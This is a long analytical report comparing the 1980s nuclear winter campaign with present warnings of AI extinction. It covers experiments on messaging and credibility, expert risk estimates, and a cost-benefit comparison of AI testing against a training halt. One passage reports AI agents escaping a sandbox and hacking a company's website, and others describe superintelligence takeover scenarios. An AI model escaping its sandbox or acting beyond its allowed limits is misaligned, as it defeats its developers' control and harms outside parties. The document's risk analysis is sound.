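In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that suggested either that justice prevails or that it often doesn't. They then watched a video that presented global warming as a threat to children. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reported that the people primed to believe in justice were 29 percent more skeptical and 21 percent less willing to act. But everyone saw the same video, so the experiment didn't test whether a dire message raises skepticism more than a milder one. With about 22 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.8 standard deviations, and experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

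A much larger set of experiments, on AI instead of the climate, found no such backlash on average. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people five headlines about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, and showed a control group none. The three studies had 10,800 participants in all, mostly American. People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Those ratings should have fallen if dire messages generally provoked disbelief.

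Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the simple claim that frightening people about a catastrophe makes them dismiss it. The findings don't refute Feinberg and Willer, who expected disbelief mainly from people with a strong faith in a just world, a trait that Hoes and Gilardi did not report on. AI was also a newer subject than global warming, and fewer people had already taken sides.

A survey at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides much weaker evidence in the same direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the responses of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised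 their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them.

The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answers they think the speaker would like. The share who called the risk a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, or about three people. It had almost no room to rise, so we can't tell from this event whether a higher estimate of the danger makes people want a different policy.

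### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi had set out to test a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants rated these harms as more likely than existential ones, and still did after reading the extinction headlines.

In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 participants, was partly meant to check such results. It found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. The distraction effect is therefore absent or small, at least on this measure.

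The measure only partly captures the complaint about distraction. Critics who make this complaint are usually thinking of laws, money and news coverage. Legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, but people who see five headlines in an online survey can rate two dangers as serious without giving up anything.

### What advocacy costs

Scientists who took part in the nuclear winter campaign risked their reputation for impartiality as well as accuracy. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment on this risk. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* reports that they asked over 1,200 Americans to read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and a single Facebook post by him. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according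 to the science magazine Eos.

Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. His credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one other specific recommendation.

The same group then ran a larger experiment in which Wilson wrote a newspaper article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared articles that only described the danger with others that added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, or a disputed one, such as compulsory flu shots. Demanding compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For climate change, the disputed proposal made almost no difference to his credibility, and the mild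 one raised it slightly compared with proposing nothing.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a far larger negative effect. Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design. Among Donald Trump's supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in Nature as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations. When Zhang offered them articles about vaccines and new coronavirus variants, 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 37 percent of those who had seen the design notice.

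Biden's supporters trusted Nature only slightly more, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in Nature, but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists as a whole.

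Zhang attributes the apparent conflict between the results for Wilson and for Nature to different degrees of advocacy. Wilson recommended policies, while Nature in effect told people how to vote. Voters can dislike a policy without feeling attacked, but this is harder when a journal opposes their own candidate.

Surprise probably mattered too. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Climate scientists have less of a reputation for neutrality to lose. Beall and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings. Readers who already assumed this would have learned little from a post urging action.

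### Scientists at protests

Two newer studies tested stronger forms of activism and seem to disagree. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and others mentioned no scientist. When the scientist joined, trust in environmental scientists did not fall, but readers were no more opposed to drilling and gave no more money to climate groups.

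In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) did find that activism can harm scientists' credibility. In their first study, participants saw a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians as slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures. In the second, participants rated the credibility of findings from a scientist arrested for blocking trains at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who taught classes.

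Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Dablander and colleagues never described a scientist who stayed out of politics, so their study could show whether joining a protest is worse than endorsing one, but not how either compares with no activism. Thürmer and colleagues did make that comparison, but each of their participants read about both scientists, one after the other, which makes any contrast more obvious than it would be in a newspaper. They also described the teacher as someone who openly answers questions and provides evidence-based information, and this praise may account for part of the gap.

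| Study | People | Advocacy | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kotcher and colleagues, 2017 | 1,235 | Facebook post on climate policy | Lower only for new nuclear power plants |
| Beall and colleagues, 2017 | 2,453 | Call for compulsory flu shots | About −0.27 standard deviations |
| Zhang, 2023 | 4,260 | Endorsement of Biden | −0.63 to −0.85 for Nature among Trump supporters |
| Dablander and colleagues, 2025 | 2,856 | Endorsing or joining a protest | None found for environmental scientists |
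| Thürmer and colleagues, 2026, first study | 491 | Rallies and letters to politicians | −0.15 for competence |
| Thürmer and colleagues, 2026, second study | 636 | Arrest at a blockade | −0.54 for credibility, −0.25 for the scientist's field |

Sagan's 1983 articles recommended a policy, not a candidate, and he was not arrested for writing them. But the policy was bitterly disputed, more like compulsory flu shots than a general call for action, and it went against a sitting president. The experiments suggest that he would have lost a little trust among Americans on average and more among Reagan's supporters.

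### Radical demands and radical tactics

Experiments also bear on whether Sagan's call to cut arsenals by more than 90 percent could have helped the supporters of a freeze. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the radical flank effect on 2,772 people. Willer and Feinberg were the psychologists who had studied dire climate warnings. Earlier research had looked mostly at real movements, whose radicals tend to demand more and also behave more disruptively, so it could not separate the effects of demands and behavior. The new experiments varied the two independently.

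In the climate experiment, participants first read about a fictional group called Climate Action Today. Depending on the version, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

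Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, which averaged 73 when the other group threw stones and 69 when it marched, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment on animal rights groups found an effect of the same size. The stone-throwers apparently made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

Radical demands had no comparable effect. Support for the moderate climate group was about 71 whether the first group's timeline was 15 years or one. But radical demands did reduce support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all human use of animals for food had far less support than one that wanted better conditions on farms.

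Sagan's proposal made radical demands through conventional tactics, so his case most resembles that of the group with extreme demands and peaceful methods that some participants read about. In both experiments, these participants supported the moderates slightly more than people who read about moderate demands and peaceful methods, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that Sagan made a freeze look more attractive, and some reason to think that the size of his demand reduced support for his own proposal.

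Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favored a helpful effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. No opponent in the experiments tried to link the moderates to the radicals, whereas Sagan's critics were free to do so.

A study of real news coverage suggests that the helpful effect of radical tactics doesn't last. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and more than 225,000 reader comments. They compared the moderate group Fridays for Future with Last Generation, whose members blocked roads. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles and commenters at left-leaning outlets became more favorable to Fridays for Future, while commenters at right-leaning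 outlets became less favorable. The benefits disappeared over longer periods. The study was observational, and people who write comments are not typical readers, but it covers years, while the experiments cover minutes.

### Admitting uncertainty

A scientist might reasonably fear that admitting doubt would make people stop listening. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in "The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers" (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain.

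People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little. Most of the loss came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust less. If the same holds for forecasts, Sagan could have allowed for ocean heat by giving a drop of "30 to 40°C" instead of 40°C and lost very little of his readers' trust.

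This finding may not hold for every forecast, because the experiments concerned facts about the present or recent past, which are usually only modestly uncertain. People might take a range as wide as that of the 1986 estimates for nuclear winter as an admission that nobody knows.

### Officials and later years

All these experiments measured the reactions of ordinary people, but a few officials decided what to do about nuclear winter. Officials have careers to protect, as well as staffs and secret briefings, and many had thought about deterrence for decades before they heard of nuclear winter. An official can also accept a warning without changing any policy, as Weinberger did. Researchers rarely get such people to take part in studies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys of the public and of AI experts are becoming regular, while there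 have been relatively few of political elites.

The experiments could still matter indirectly if officials follow public opinion. But a shift of three percentage points, measured minutes after people saw a graphic, may fade before the next election. Zhang left open whether Trump supporters' distrust of Nature would last. Survey participants who read one message also don't hear critics attack it for several years, as Americans did with nuclear winter.

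In Ingram's poll, 9 percent of the Americans and 5 percent of the Britons claimed a good understanding of nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s. Only 5 and 2 percent claimed one from recent academic studies. These answers suggest that some people still remembered the first campaign after forty years, but they don't show whether those people remembered Sagan as a prophet or an alarmist.

None of the experiments tested the effect of a failed forecast, such as Sagan's about Kuwait. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing people a scientist's warning, telling them later that it had turned out wrong, and then asking whether they believed the next one. Such a test would come closer than any of these experiments to showing whether the direst projections damage scientists' credibility.

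## Estimates of AI catastrophe compared with the nuclear winter claims

Scientists and company heads now warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and many of them give a probability, which TTAPS never did. These warnings only partly resemble the nuclear winter claims, and some of the differences make the AI claims harder to check.

### The claims and the numbers

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) finds it paradoxical that the signers included the chief executives of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement was one sentence long and gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different views could sign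 it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a far stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human, using anything like present methods, it will pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone. They want an international ban on building one. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* makes a similar case and includes a guess that a child born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school.

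The warning that reached the most people came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. That is five times the highest estimate of Parade's readership, though views and readers are not directly comparable. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, including catastrophes caused by people and governments misusing AI. *The three main doctrines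 on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this estimate, along with one of 50 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

The typical AI researcher gives a lower figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites, for comparison, a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because some gave very high answers.

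*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives more recent figures. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

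*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

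| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| The same experts | One AI event kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |
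| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Anthropic's head of alignment, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | No date | 10–25% |

The number 10 appears in four of these rows, with a different meaning each time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists different definitions of "doom" as one reason estimates diverge, along with different assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

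The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that all estimates of the probability of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. AI has never caused an extinction, and no tested theory covers the subject. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgment, and skill at forecasting elections doesn't show that they can judge an unprecedented event.

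The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives this argument some support. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, some experts and others "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate forecasting. The experts put the long-term danger from AI several times higher than the superforecasters did. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results give no reason to prefer either estimate.

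Governments still can't avoid the problem by ignoring the estimates, because doing nothing means acting as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but somebody still has to choose the range.

### Who has made the comparison

Few people have compared the AI warnings with nuclear winter in print. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers wartime secrecy, the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, arms treaties and reactor safety, but not nuclear winter. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) describes a Lancet study that names malicious use of AI and nuclear war as unlikely but possible causes of extinction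 this century, without drawing a lesson from either.

*Today’s AI Threat*, a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the most direct comparison, calling AI "more like nuclear winter than nuclear war". It criticizes the 2023 statement, which encourages people to picture the danger as a single sudden blow. The essay recommends nuclear winter as a better model because the harm spreads from one global system to another in ways that are hard to predict. Its examples are disinformation, political polarization and synthetic media, all of which already do damage. This model fits the recent research on food and trade after a nuclear war much better than it fits Sagan's all-or-nothing campaign. The Bulletin's leaders were also cautious about extinction. Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, quotes their then chief executive as saying in 2024 that "we're not yet convinced that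 it's existential".

Ben Landau-Taylor uses nuclear winter as a warning against exaggeration in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), which describes AI doom as the latest in a series of predicted catastrophes that includes overpopulation and exhausted resources. In this account, careful thinkers show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, popularizers announce that it is close, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. Landau-Taylor adds that the nuclear winter models proved wrong, first in Kuwait and then in 2017, when smoke from Canadian wildfires left the stratosphere sooner than predicted.

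Landau-Taylor judges the nuclear winter models too harshly. The Kuwait smoke never reached the stratosphere, so it could not show how long smoke stays there, and the Canadian smoke did rise by absorbing sunlight, as the theory predicts. But Landau-Taylor is right that evidence that something could happen is not evidence that it will happen soon. Landau-Taylor ends the essay by asking readers to judge each forecast on its technical merits, so the series can't settle the question about AI.

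In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) makes a similar argument without mentioning nuclear winter. One of Mueller's examples is Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. Morgenthau was wrong that a war would come, but his error does not show whether TTAPS were right about the effects of one.

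Nobody seems to have argued at length that the nuclear winter campaign succeeded and that AI researchers should copy it. The nearest thing to such an argument is a 2022 award from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against the dangers of AI. It honored eight nuclear winter scientists for reducing the risk of nuclear war, although the policy record gives little support for such a large claim. None of these writers compares the two cases point by point, so the comparison below is this report's own.

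### Conditional forecasts and single numbers

TTAPS forecast how much the land would cool if a war set enough cities on fire. They did not have to say how likely a war was, and their forecast could be right even if one never came. Most AI estimates instead combine several questions into one number, such as whether anyone will build a dangerous system, whether it will escape control, and whether people will fail to stop it. Someone who gives each of these a 46 percent chance arrives at about 10 percent overall. Someone who is certain of the first two and gives the last a 10 percent chance gets about the same result, even though the two disagree widely on each question.

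The overall estimate of AI risk also depends on how people react to it. Some panelists at the Forecasting Research Institute expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a warning also leads to such rules, it makes its own forecast wrong. A forecast of cooling after a war doesn't have this problem, because people's reaction to the forecast doesn't change how smoke behaves.

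Some AI claims are also conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares put the condition in their title, and the institute separates slow progress from rapid progress. Critics can then say which part they reject. Klainerman mainly doubts the condition. He argues that present systems improve parts of their own software under human direction, which is far short of an AI that keeps improving itself unaided. Biologists can make many components of a living cell but have never assembled one that works. The analogy shows that the last step can be much harder than the earlier ones, but not that it is impossible. Klainerman also expects humans to go on supplying the new ideas. That prediction seems less likely to hold now that OpenAI has announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

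### Models and judgment

The nuclear winter dispute made progress because other groups could rerun the calculation and add what TTAPS had left out. AI forecasters have arguments and trends, but no accepted set of equations in which a critic can correct one input and see how the result changes.

Agreement between forecasts can mislead in both fields. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The agreement probably reflects the models' training more than the risk, since they all learn from much the same text. Similarly, the early nuclear winter calculations agreed because the groups had used nearly the same estimates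 of smoke.

The contrast between the fields is smaller than it looks. TTAPS used a physical model of how smoke affects sunlight, but its figure for the amount of smoke was a guess.

### What researchers can test

Researchers could not test the TTAPS predictions directly, since that would have meant burning a hundred cities, but they can examine AI systems today. In 2026 the public learned that AI agents at OpenAI had escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini suggests that the incident helped Coxon's post spread because it was a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

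The incident is good evidence that present systems can get past the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, which would require a system able to kill billions of people and a reason for it to do so. Forecasters have to extrapolate from today's systems to more capable ones, just as nuclear winter researchers had to extrapolate from Kuwait's burning oil wells to burning cities.

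Inspectors also lack a good instrument for showing in advance that an AI system will cause harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty, by contrast, could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers are trying to read the internal workings of AI systems, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

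The passage of time will test the AI forecasts only weakly. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views, that the risk of extinction by 2036 is 10 percent and that it is zero. If humanity survives to 2036, that person should lower the weight on the 10 percent view only from 50 to about 47 percent. Many others will nonetheless conclude that the forecasters were wrong.

### Who gives the warning

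Critics accused the TTAPS scientists, none of whom had built nuclear weapons, of serving disarmament. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who are building it, and critics accuse them of promoting the technology. A company can benefit if people believe its product is powerful enough to end the world. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public.

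This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to everyone who gives these warnings. Coxon accused both former employers of gambling with people's lives, which is bad publicity for them. Some warnings also come from outside the companies. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that the race between companies could end in extinction. Livermore's 1983 study was persuasive because a weapons laboratory had no obvious reason to want its result. A warning from an AI company is less persuasive in this respect because the company may gain or lose by it.

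The builders' warnings also undermine Sagan's assumption that leaders who believed in the catastrophe would hold back. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records an objection to comparing AI with nuclear war, that a nuclear attacker threatens only the other side while an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. But a nuclear winter would also destroy the attacker, and Sagan expected this to deter an attack. Some people who say they believe in the danger of AI are building the systems anyway. Each company may think that the others would continue without it, a problem that belief in the danger does not solve by itself.

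### What the campaigners demand

Sagan wanted governments to give up weapons they already had and hoped never to use, whereas AI campaigners want to limit a technology that is still being developed and that people use every day. Limiting AI therefore means giving up more benefits, though nobody has to destroy an existing arsenal. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz list other obstacles: private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons; software is much easier to move and hide than warheads; and AI can change a great deal while diplomats are still negotiating.

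A warning about AI can also encourage people to build it. The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that human-level AI was near wanted to slow it down but sped it up. Landau-Taylor likewise thinks Yudkowsky's early predictions helped inspire the founders of the leading AI companies. Warnings about nuclear winter had a similar but much weaker effect, when some strategists used them to argue for smaller and more accurate warheads.

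### Which lessons still apply

The two cases differ too much to expect an AI campaign to turn out as Sagan's did. But Hatz argues that a cautionary lesson doesn't require close similarity, and several of the mistakes made in 1983 had little to do with physics.

Sagan described the nuclear winter results in Parade almost eight weeks before other scientists could read the paper. According to Smithsonian magazine, the criticism that followed came partly from scientists who resented the use of personal fame for advocacy. Coxon's post had no paper behind it, and Forlini complained that it contained no documents, no specific incidents and no proposal that regulators could act on. Someone who expects a disaster within five years can answer that peer review is too slow. That justifies skipping the journal but not the evidence, since anyone can put a technical report online on the day of the announcement.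 A former employee may also not be free to publish internal documents. This objection is harder to answer, and it is a good argument for giving outside inspectors access to the companies.

Forecasts of catastrophe should keep the worst case apart from the likely one, because readers easily confuse the two, as they did with AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025. AI 2027 treated 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, but the median forecasts behind it ranged from 2028 to 2032. A footnote explained this, and so did the foreword after critics misunderstood the title. The biologists' 1983 paper on nuclear winter caused the same kind of confusion because its abstract omitted a condition stated in the text.

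This advice could lead officials to consider the likely case and ignore the worst one. The philosopher Huw Price made this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that had dismissed talk of AI extinction as a distraction. Price argued that when everyone's life is at stake, people who want to dismiss the concern need an extremely strong case and should ask how likely they are to be mistaken. A false alarm can waste money and credibility, but nobody could correct a false reassurance afterwards. This is a good reason to report the worst case prominently, while still keeping it distinct from the likely one. The advice also doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the worst case is the likely one and therefore have to defend the forecast itself.

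AI policy should not depend on a sharp threshold between safety and danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose a low number because nobody knows where the danger begins. Lawmakers can fairly reply that a rule needs a number, and that START worked well enough with a limit of 6,000 warheads, which did not correspond to any physical threshold. Such a limit is a problem only when people claim that everything below it is safe, as Sagan did. It should be presented as a practical choice that can be revised in light of later evidence.

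**People are likely to read revisions as refutations.** When Thompson and Schneider predicted a nuclear autumn instead of a nuclear winter in 1986, many people concluded that the danger had gone. If AI progress turned out to be slow, the Forecasting Research Institute experts' estimate would drop from 10 to 2 percent, and journalists would probably report that the experts had backed down. But a 2 percent chance of 800 million deaths still amounts to 16 million expected deaths. Forecasters can prepare for this reaction by saying in advance which findings would change their estimates, and by how much. They should still be willing to revise. Some revisions really are refutations, as the forecast of months of frost showed, and a campaign that treats every correction as a public relations problem will miss them.

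Measures against AI catastrophe should also make sense under milder estimates. In the nuclear winter debate, the forecast of famine outlasted the forecast of freezing temperatures because famine required much less cooling. Marcus (2026) thinks, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that talk of the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the real risks of AI, although experiments have not found that such talk makes people care less about present harms. A measure that also reduces ordinary accidents should appeal to both Marcus and Coxon.

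### Two measures at 1 percent and 20 percent

A rough calculation shows which policies depend on the disputed number. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and each life is worth $1 million, far less than American agencies assume. The loss would be $800 trillion. The costs and effects of the two measures are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible, and the calculation ignores discounting.

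The cheap measure is outside testing of the most capable AI systems, with mandatory incident reporting. It costs $100 million a year, or $2.5 billion over 25 years. The estimate assumes that it reduces the risk of catastrophe by only a thousandth, say from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, and prevents a tenth of smaller disasters. The experts in the table gave a 62 percent chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion by 2050. If half of that chance is for events costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $31 billion, and preventing a tenth of it saves about $3 billion.

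The expensive measure is a 20-year worldwide halt to training more capable AI. We assume it costs 2 percent of the world's output, or about $2.4 trillion a year, and halves the risk of catastrophe.

| Measure | Cost | Expected benefit at a 1% risk | Expected benefit at a 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and incident reports | $2.5 billion | $11 billion | $163 billion |
| Twenty-year halt | $48 trillion | $4 trillion | $80 trillion |

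Testing is worthwhile at either figure, and the smaller disasters alone would justify it. The halt is worthwhile at 20 percent but not at 1 percent, and it breaks even at 12 percent. That is inside Amodei's range and just above the experts' figure for rapid progress, so reasonable people can disagree about the halt even if they accept every other assumption.

The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much as its probability. If it means the death of all 8 billion people, the halt is justified when the risk is above 1.2 percent. If it also includes the loss of the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's calculation, the threshold falls to one in five million, and almost any evidence would justify the halt.

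Testing is the measure that everyone can accept, but there is a serious objection to relying on it. If the risk really is 20 percent, testing is well worth its cost but still leaves a 19.98 percent chance of catastrophe. The main value of testing may be what people learn from it. A government that thinks 1 percent and 20 percent equally likely should reject the halt, because the average risk of 10.5 percent is below the break-even point. If it could find out which figure was right before deciding, the information would be worth $16 trillion on average. Tests of present systems can supply only a small part of that information, but even a thousandth of that value would be more than six times what the testing costs.
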